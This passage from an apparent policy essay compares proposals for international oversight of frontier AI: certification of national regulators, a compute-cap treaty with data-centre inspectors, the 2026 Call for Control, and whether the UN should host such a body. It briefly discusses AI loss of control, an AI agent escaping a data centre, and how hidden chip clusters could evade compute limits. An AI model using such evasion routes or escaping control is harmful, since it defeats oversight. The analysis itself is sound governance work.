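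Castora now has to ban the cars. Suppose Meridia's carmakers lose $10 billion a year in sales, while a proper regulator and the delays it causes would cost Meridia's AI developers $2 billion. The carmakers, who had no interest in AI regulation before, now have a strong reason to demand it. Meridia's parliament gives the regulator money and powers, the assessors return, the IAIO issues the certificate, and the cars go on sale again.

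The result depends on how much each side needs the other's trade. If Castora and its partners bought cars worth only 500 million dollars, Meridia could ignore the ban. If Castora's hospitals ran on Meridian software, Castora might suffer more from a ban than Meridia would. The founders therefore need large markets, or control of something others cannot easily replace, such as advanced chips. Trager and colleagues hope that a few major players would be enough to start with and that the trade rules would bring in the rest.

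The ban would also be difficult to enforce at the border. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes letting members keep out any goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified state. If a third country built a car with Meridian software, Castora's customs officers would have to know that to stop it. A chatbot used over the internet doesn't go through customs, so Castora would need a separate rule for it.

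The IAIO would also certify governments rather than companies, so a company in a certified country could still release a dangerous model or hide an incident. In the Medicare case, the IAIO's assessors would have asked whether American law required OpenAI to report the breach and whether any regulator enforced that requirement, but they would not have found the breach themselves.

Trager and colleagues leave out AI systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect those to need different rules. National laws often exempt these systems too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the EU's AI Act as the clearest case and finds similar exemptions across its sample. A body that certifies national laws would therefore not cover the systems those laws exempt.

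The IAIO would need a founding agreement among its members, and it could start without the UN. A later agreement could make it a UN specialised agency like ICAO, or it could stay outside the UN.

### A treaty with inspectors in data centres

The most demanding proposals concern computing power. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model can do.

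An early treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have required governments to report the number and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but on inspections it committed them only to negotiating a procedure in good faith. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a new agency similar to the IAEA. Owners of large computing facilities would report their use to it, and eventually the hardware would send the figures automatically. The agency and its members would agree on limits with legal force in the member countries, and members would restrict exports of advanced hardware to non-member countries.

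Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, present a much more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop companies from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They reject a joint international project to build such AI because, they argue, nobody yet knows how to align it with human values.

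The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. As many countries as possible would join the agreement, but few would have a say in changing it. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where companies develop frontier AI and keeps the agreement flexible. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and the two leading governments could also check each other independently.

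The main rule would limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, a one followed by 24 zeros. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low; Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as many calculations as it allows to train its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

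To enforce the rule, member governments would first have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest doing this through mandatory reports, sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these sites to check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspections.

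An H100 chip working at half its top speed in a low-precision format performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A hidden cluster at the 16-chip limit could therefore break the approval rule by reaching 10²² calculations in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban. Several hidden clusters working together would need less time.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let developers build more capable models with the same number of calculations. The coalition would therefore also restrict some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. It could impose export controls and sanctions on governments that refused to join and, if necessary, directly disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues justify acting against non-members by estimating that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company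 caught up. If the United States and China both stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

They acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. Governments could use the inspection system without the halt, for example by setting a much higher threshold and requiring an independent test above it. In either case, the UN would have little to decide because the Executive Council would hold the power.

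### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page statement with three demands. Companies should test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

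The new institution would have three of the six functions of a safety body. The signatories leave evaluation to companies and outside evaluators, and incident reporting to governments and regional organisations. The UN already has the Panel for scientific assessment.

The signatories chose cautious verbs. A government could "explore" the subject by attending one meeting on it, and an institution could "enable" verification by employing inspectors or by publishing a method that governments use to check one another. Some news reports overstated the demand. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that the body would verify compliance, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* described one that would set binding standards and carry out checks. The signatories also did not say that the UN should host the body. The phrase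 "UN member states" covers nearly every government in the world, and those governments could set up a body inside or outside the UN.

The Finnish president's website lists 22 signatories: Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, since both Stubb and his prime minister signed for Finland. More than half of the countries are European. The others include Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none are from Latin America or the Caribbean. Stanciuc counted 21 countries in the version that the Dutch government released the next day. The difference may be due to a late signature or to counting Finland twice. The statement remains open for endorsement, but the Finnish list shows no additions since the day of the launch.

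The twenty signatories make up about a tenth of the UN's membership and do not include the most important countries for frontier AI. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Two days earlier, US President Donald Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. France has its own initiative, the Paris Call for AI Safety, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by 10 November (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

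Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong argued for signing on the usual grounds that AI risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also reports that Guterres welcomed the statement the day it launched.

Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders should look to existing laws instead of a global agreement. He told reporters that an agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and their laws against hacking. If executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions, he said, the irresponsible behaviour would soon stop. Enforcement would probably be faster, as he says, but it would be up to the governments that have such laws and jurisdiction over the companies.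 A country like Kenya would still depend on their decisions.

### Guterres's request at Bridgetown

Two months later, Guterres added a deadline, calling on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight". He was speaking at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN hosted with Barbados on 23 November. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report, he suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight.

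The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reports that he wanted countries to use comparable assessments and common terms, though he was not asking for identical laws. He also wanted them to learn from one another's serious incidents and become able to test AI in their own conditions. A UN-supported network for building such skills already had 27 centres in five regions, and he had proposed a fund for more.

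A year is a short time for this, since governments spent eleven months negotiating the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue alone. The UN calendar has two opportunities before or close to the deadline: the second Global Dialogue in May 2027 and the review of the Global Digital Compact, which begins that September. AFP described international regulation as little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead.

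### What the two requests leave open

The signatories of the Call want states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, but they don't define one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that governments would still have to negotiate it. A threshold based on computing power, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, is relatively easy to check but reveals little about what a model can do. A capability threshold measures the danger more directly, but somebody has to test the model first. If the developer runs that test, it controls when governments learn that the model has crossed the threshold.

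The body's powers are just as unclear. Neither the signatories nor Guterres, in the remarks that news agencies reported, said whether the overseers could enter a data centre, demand a model or publish a finding against a government's wishes. "Independent oversight" could therefore describe the IAIO, a panel of professors or the inspectors in the compute treaty.

They did not choose a host either. The UN is the obvious candidate, but when Guterres was asked about global governance at Bridgetown, he said that institutions like the UN reflect the world of 1945 and need reform.

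Nobody has said who would pay for an international body. The fund that Guterres proposed would instead help countries build their own skills.

### A successor not yet chosen

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by 1 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, and any of the five permanent members can block a candidate. The next term is due to start on 1 January and last five years, according to Malay Mail's *How the next UN secretary‑general will be chosen* (2026).

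Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads UNCTAD, led the Council's ninth informal vote on 20 November with ten votes in favour, but two permanent members opposed her. In the tenth vote she had eleven in favour and four against (Enikos, *ΟΗΕ*, 2026). Patrika's *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!* reports that Guterres has refused to stay on as a caretaker after 1 January. Massoud's *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (2026) points out that the UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council cannot agree. A late decision would not be unusual, since the Council settled on Kofi Annan on 13 December in 1996.

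So there is no successor yet to accept or drop the Bridgetown request. Guterres said he would advise his successor that humanity needs proper control of AI to keep control of its own world. Some contenders have relevant experience, though this does not commit them to supporting a new AI body. Rafael Grossi, who came second in the ninth vote, runs the IAEA and its nuclear inspections. Lana Nusseibeh is a minister in the United Arab Emirates, whose foreign minister signed the Call. Michelle Bachelet, a declared candidate in January, led work on a 2021 report as the UN's human rights chief. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems that put human rights at high risk.

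### The designs and the six functions

None of the designs covers all six functions in any detail. Only the Call explicitly asks for a body that brings states together when a model becomes dangerous.

| Design | Scientific assessment | Evaluation | Technical standards | Incident reporting | Verification | Emergency convening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Supports the Panel | No | Could support a standards exchange | No | No | Could advise the Secretary-General |
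| Commission on Frontier AI | Main task | No | No | No | No | No |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | No | Possibly, as part of monitoring | Main task | Not specified | Possibly, from self-reports to inspections | Not specified |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | No | Experts could study its models | No | No | Could support it with AI tools | No |
| AI Safety Project (joint laboratory) | Supplies new research | Develops tests, if it gets access to models | No | No | No | No |
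| International AI Organization (certification) | No | Left to national regulators | Main task | Only if its standards require it | Checks states' rules and enforcement | Not specified |
| Compute treaty of Scher and colleagues | No | Not its purpose | Sets limits on training and research | Covers chips, not AI failures | Main task | The Executive Council could meet |
| Institution in the Call for Control | Left to existing mechanisms | Left to companies and outside evaluators | Yes | Left to governments and regional organisations | "Enables" it, by unspecified means | Yes, when a model crosses a threshold |
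| Framework that Guterres requested | Left to the Panel | Shared testing regime | Shared safety measures | Lessons from serious incidents | Independent oversight, undefined | Not specified |

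## Does universal membership make the UN the right host?

The main argument for choosing the UN as host is that almost every state belongs to it, but getting 193 governments to agree is difficult, which is the main argument against. The weight of each argument depends on the body's job, because writing a scientific report and running a secret test of an unreleased model require very different members.

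### Arguments for the UN

The argument from risk has three premises. A failure in a frontier model can harm people in any country. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in how others control it. The UN is the only general political forum where almost every government has a seat. If all three hold, the UN should host the AI safety body.

*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasts the G7 summit of June 2026, where heads of state and technology executives took part while everyone else looked on, with the Panel, which all 193 UN members set up. Governments want to take part. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

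But a government's seat at the UN does not guarantee its people a say. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and some member governments do not hold free elections. People at risk may also need protection more than representation. If twelve governments could stop a dangerous AI release and a body of all 193 could not, a Kenyan would be safer relying on the twelve, provided they gave harm in Kenya the same weight as harm at home. They might not, and that is the best reason to give Kenya a seat.

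Accascina bases his argument on countries' access to information rather than their votes. He divides AI policy into a demand side, where countries receive and use AI, and a supply side, where companies build, test and release it. He finds almost all of the UN's work on the demand side. He argues that most members cannot test a frontier model, so they depend on assurances from the few governments that can, and that those governments decide in their own interest. He concludes that a multilateral body should test on everyone's behalf. In July 2026 he cited a recent case in which the US government took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then two weeks later let about a hundred American institutions use it. European officials complained publicly about their dependence on such decisions.

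But the other governments lack test results, and they could get those without a UN body. The institutes in London and Washington could publish more of their findings, or share them through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Finlay wants to link to the Panel. A UN unit relying on the same voluntary agreements would see the same models and might only endorse the same findings. Its one clear advantage would be a duty to report to every member, which would help little if the companies could forbid it to publish.

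A single forum might also prevent conflicting rules. Developers sell the same model in many countries. If each government writes its own tests, a developer can face contradictory demands, and countries without tests get a model that nobody has checked for local use. Governments should write the tests in a forum that includes all of them, where they can agree on one set. Finlay points to aviation, where ICAO replaced differing national rules. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that exclusive technology clubs increase the risk of fragmented standards and incompatible systems, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

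Governments that belong to the same forum may still disagree about its rules. In late 2025 the General Assembly created a permanent cybersecurity forum, the Global Mechanism. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that at the forum's first full session, in July 2026, Russia and several other countries wanted any new rules to be legally binding, while the United States and most Western governments wanted them to be voluntary. ICAO is also a weaker precedent than it looks, since governments founded it by separate treaty in 1944, a year before the UN existed. Even if governments do agree on a single rule, it can be worse than several if they set it at the level the least willing of them will accept.

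The last argument is that rivals already meet at the UN. Competing governments need a way to talk before a crisis, and the United States, China and Russia all have permanent missions in New York. Using the UN is therefore quicker and safer than creating a new forum, which takes years and which either side may refuse to join if the other has designed it. But rivals that want a result often negotiate it elsewhere. In September 2026, the United States and China reached a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents in the same week that they spoke about AI in the Security Council. The rest of the world has no part in that deal, however, and the two governments could abandon it when relations sour, while their UN missions would probably remain.

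### Objections to a body of 193

Consensus is slow and tends to produce vague texts, because a government that dislikes a clause can hold out until the others soften it. Oweke saw this in the negotiations over the Panel. In November 2026, about 100 countries failed to win agreement to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Stimson Center, a US think tank, observed after an earlier Security Council debate that technologies now evolve faster than diplomats can reach consensus.

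The General Assembly can vote instead, as it did on the Panel's members, though a vote does not win the support of the governments that oppose the decision. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, argues that governments move quickly when they want to, citing the creation of the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s and of the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. But small groups of governments set up both outside the UN, so the examples are better evidence for a club than for a universal body.

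A better reply is that slow consensus mainly hinders creating a body or changing its powers, and need not slow the daily work unless members insist on approving that too. Governments needed eleven months to agree on the Panel's terms. The Panel, which didn't need governments to approve its work, then wrote its first report in about three months and published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after the attack. The UN's climate panel, by comparison, takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports. One drawback of working quickly is that the Panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, as Oweke notes in a Council on Foreign Relations article.

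Members may also trade safety for other things they want. Most have no frontier developer, and many want chips, investment and training more than testing standards. Bradley McNeil argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that UN texts since 2019 have consistently presented AI adoption as a condition of development, even as the UN warns of serious risks. At a Security Council debate in November 2026, India's ambassador raised technology denial and the risk of deeper inequality as well as terrorists' misuse of AI, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

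Such bargaining is not always harmful. Suppose that 40 countries withhold support for a testing standard until richer members promise them computing power. If the richer members agree, the standard gains 40 supporters and its content stays the same. Ho and colleagues based their Frontier AI Collaborative on this kind of exchange. But if the richer members drop the strictest test to win those votes instead, everyone is less safe. The objection therefore applies mainly to bargaining over a standard's content, rather than over what members receive for supporting it.

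Universal membership also gives a say to governments with poor human rights records. An AI model can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, but it can also help police find dissidents, and a government that wants to use it that way will not want the UN to test for that ability. Such governments can also use procedure to keep organisations out. At the July session of the cybersecurity forum, Russia blocked non-governmental organisations whose earlier assessments it considered politicised, and European governments in turn rejected some of the Russian applicants.

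A body limited to democracies would avoid some of these disputes, but it would exclude China. Excluding China would not reduce the harm done by an AI agent that escaped from a Chinese data centre, and even governments that agree on little else share an interest in hearing about such an escape early. Universal membership is a bigger problem when members choose what to test for, since any of them could try to remove a test that embarrasses it.

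UN entities also work against each other. According to Oweke's account from inside the negotiations, several have conflicting mandates on AI and compete for a shrinking pool of donor money. They fight over who does what, lobby governments for negotiating positions that favour them, and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments responded by trying to confine the UN's role in the Panel to administration and logistics.

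The UN nonetheless keeps adding forums on AI. The ITU's commission of executives and leaders has more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was due to launch a forum on AI in peace and security on 22 October 2026. WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) lists among the forum's aims voluntary guidelines for makers of military AI tools and a shared lexicon, because people use words such as "safety" and "autonomy" differently.

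An AI safety body could become one more competitor among UN agencies. A clear mandate and its own assessed income might give it less reason to chase donors, but these may not be enough, because the ITU and UNESCO have their own treaties and assessed income and both have still moved into AI. To prevent this, the founders would have to write down which existing UN work the new body replaces, and some agency would have to give up that work.

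Finally, a broad agenda can crowd out frontier risks. The first Global Dialogue lasted two days and drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations. If every delegation had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken over eight hours, and safety was only one of the subjects. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested to Stokel-Walker that governments handle what they can at national or regional level and leave cross-border problems, such as monitoring AI incidents, to the UN. A narrow mandate would keep other subjects from crowding out frontier risks, but it would also confirm the fears of people who think frontier risks already get too much attention.

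### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council, with 15 members, is the UN's alternative to a meeting of all member states. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency to hold the first Council meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

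Four guests briefed the ministers and ambassadors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for common testing standards, stronger evaluation and verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Yoshua Bengio called for licensing frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face saw the greatest danger in unequal access to powerful AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong and weak states, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

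Three of the four guests ran AI companies. The IPS Journal article complains that, apart from member states' representatives, no women spoke, nor did anyone from civil society or the developing world. It adds that France could have included a woman by inviting Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the Panel. Australia has no seat on the Council either. On the day of the meeting, its prime minister was in New York telling reporters about the Medicare breach.

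Members and guests disagreed about whether AI belonged on the Council's agenda. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it spreads expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat said before the meeting that loss of control fell "squarely within" the Council's mandate, and wondered whether interacting algorithms could one day start a war. Amodei likewise said that such grave risks were a matter for the Council and not only for ministries of economics or technology.

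The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices and help countries build their own expertise. Russia's UN mission objected that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach at the expense of specialised forums open to all, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Russia's preference for inclusive forums is surprising, because it holds a veto in the Council and only one of 193 votes in the Assembly. One possible motive is that it would rather see AI discussed where nobody can issue binding orders.

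Many members also said that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies. The IPS Journal article warns that this risks leaving nobody in charge, because everyone shares the responsibility. It adds that the Council's mandate kept labour, inequality, discrimination, young people's mental health and online violence against women out of the meeting. These harms are already affecting people, and the article argues that they can be just as serious as losing control of an AI agent. The Umeå researchers had made a similar complaint about the Panel's first report.

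The meeting had modest results. Latvia, which held the Council presidency in November, said the Council did not intend to create a global framework for regulating AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak, *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). Latvia and Greece set up an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November. The Council held an open debate on technology and conflict on 24 November.

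Representatives of 85 UN members took part in that debate. The speakers included the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, the research director of the International Peace Institute and a vice-president of Microsoft, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). The meeting was more representative than the one in September, but frontier AI was now one of many topics, alongside drones, disinformation and peacekeeping. Pakistan, for example, insisted that humans must keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and asked for developing countries to help shape new technologies (News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026)). Latvia had chosen a wide theme, so the larger number of speakers does not fully explain the loss of focus. The two meetings suggest that the country in the chair can decide which complaint about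 crowding out comes true.

The Security Council's small membership did not guarantee agreement either. When Slovenia organised a joint statement on AI and security on 31 December 2025, only France, Denmark and Greece supported it, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) finds that the Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks, and that its permanent members are too far from agreement to create a dedicated body. It recommends regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing expert groups.

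### The objections apply to some functions and not others

Scientific assessment is the task best suited to universal membership, because it needs no secrets and every government can use the report. Slow consensus does little damage as long as governments do not edit the text. Even so, governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the Panel. Developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide its administration, and more influence over who sat on it, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The founders of a new body would probably face the same argument.

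Incident reporting also works better when every country takes part. An AI agent can break into a computer in any country, and a country outside the system might neither warn others nor receive a warning. Staff can pass on an alert without a vote, so a large membership wouldn't slow alerts much. Companies and governments would still not want to share some details with all 193 members, so the body would need to send a short alert to every member and a fuller file to the few that have to act on it.

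Universal membership does the most harm in confidential testing. Suppose that each government receiving a secret test report has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* governments is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 per cent for ten governments and about 86 per cent for 193. The real figures are unknown, but a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model would make some estimate of this kind. Some governments might also use the report to carry out attacks of their own. All 193 could safely learn whether a model had passed, but only some of them should see the details of how it failed.

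A few dozen engineers can draft a technical standard faster than 193 delegations can, but the standard prevents clashes only if many governments adopt it, so wide membership is more useful after the drafting is done. For verification, the most important members are countries with large data centres, but others matter too, because a company could move its chips to a state that hasn't agreed to inspections. As many countries as possible should therefore be required to admit inspectors, though access to the findings should be limited.

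In an emergency, the first call has to go to a handful of people. The Security Council is small enough for that, but the country under attack may not have a seat on it, as Australia did not. A body that convenes states would need a fixed core group and a rule that automatically adds affected governments.

### Weighted boards and small technical councils

A universal body does not have to give every member an equal say in its decisions. The International Monetary Fund has 191 members but gives larger economies more votes. An AI safety body could weight votes too, though any weighting would have a drawback. Weighting by computing power would put the United States and China in charge of examining their own companies. Weighting by population would favour India and China, and weighting by contributions would favour donors.

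A board with two groups of members might avoid the worst of this. It could have eight seats for countries that host frontier developers or can test their models, and 16 that the other members fill by regional election. A new standard would need a majority in each group, which would prevent the 16 from passing rules that the eight will ignore, or the eight from passing rules that suit only themselves. However, four governments in the first group could block any new standard. To reduce the harm from a deadlock, the founders could let either group issue a warning alone and require both to agree before a standard is relaxed. Countries that already wanted more influence over the Panel might still object to having less voting power than they have in the General Assembly.

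The IPS Journal article recommends a different safeguard, an independent technical body modelled on the one that serves the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention. The OECD body's staff assess how well each country applies the convention, and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so one country cannot block a finding alone. The same rule would stop a government from vetoing criticism of its own AI regulator, unless an ally also objected. The countries with the most important AI companies have plenty of allies who could do so.

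To keep sensitive details secret, a small technical council could read the full test reports and tell other member states only whether a model had passed, failed or given an unclear result. Finding suitable council members would be difficult. The IPS Journal article explains that the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. AI has no equivalent group of officials, since few countries have an AI ministry and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. The heads of national AI institutes would be the natural candidates, but most UN members have no such institute, so the seats would go mainly to the governments whose assurances other countries already depend on.

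## Would the United States, China and the AI companies accept it?

Even the UK AI Security Institute, the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, can lose access to them because another government asks. In September 2026 the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials had judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Mythos 5.1 model, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the decision in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing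 Trump Policy*.

A UN body would be in a weaker position than Britain, which is a close American ally and already had working agreements with the companies. The same few governments also control much of the hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that controls who rents chips abroad could greatly help international inspectors, or stop them from learning anything. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

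### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States still signed the summit's main statement, along with 85 other countries, though it had refused to sign the previous year's statement in Paris. Free Malaysia Today reports that the Delhi statement listed voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as a sign that AI companies approved of the text.

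Washington has since accepted more safety work at home. On 29 September, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and includes no other governments. Ten days later, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Rozen wrote in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting.

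Trump's opposition to international rules has not shifted in the same way. In late November, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. But at a summit in Shenzhen that month, he said that the technology had some bad elements and that people had to watch it.

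These decisions suggest that the administration objects mainly to an authority above its own. It has let Britain test American models, and it is discussing incidents with China. An international body that asked American officials to pass on some of the incident reports they collect would therefore have a better chance of being accepted than one that sent inspectors to an American data centre. But the UN's involvement could lead the administration to refuse even that modest request. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond blunt discussion depended on convincing the US government and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task".

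### China

China's government speaks in favour of inclusive forums, as its UN ambassador did in the Security Council in September 2026, but it has also founded an AI organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

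Guterres attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Chinese President Xi Jinping had proposed in 2023. He said every nation needed a seat at the table. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries), according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

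*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a self-published account of a foreign ministry briefing, reports that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement. The ministry's spokesman said China would now promote the organisation's "physical operation", so it had probably not started operating. He wanted it to concentrate on practical cooperation and building skills in developing countries.

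WAICO would therefore compete with a UN safety body more for members' attention and money than for the same work. Governments could easily belong to both. China supports WAICO and forums open to every country, but it might still refuse to let foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model.

### What the two governments have agreed with each other

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Each statement has only one sentence on the channel, with no starting date or definition of an incident.

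In a speech before Trump's trip to China in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue would then cover some of a safety body's work, though exchanging methods is much less sensitive than exchanging models. Bessent also warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

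Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is broader and vaguer: Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

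The Shenzhen meeting may count as the exchange the governments had promised for November. By 1 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, each government first needs a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they probably need technical staff to run the channel. The reporting duty that Trump's task force announced in October could form part of the American system.

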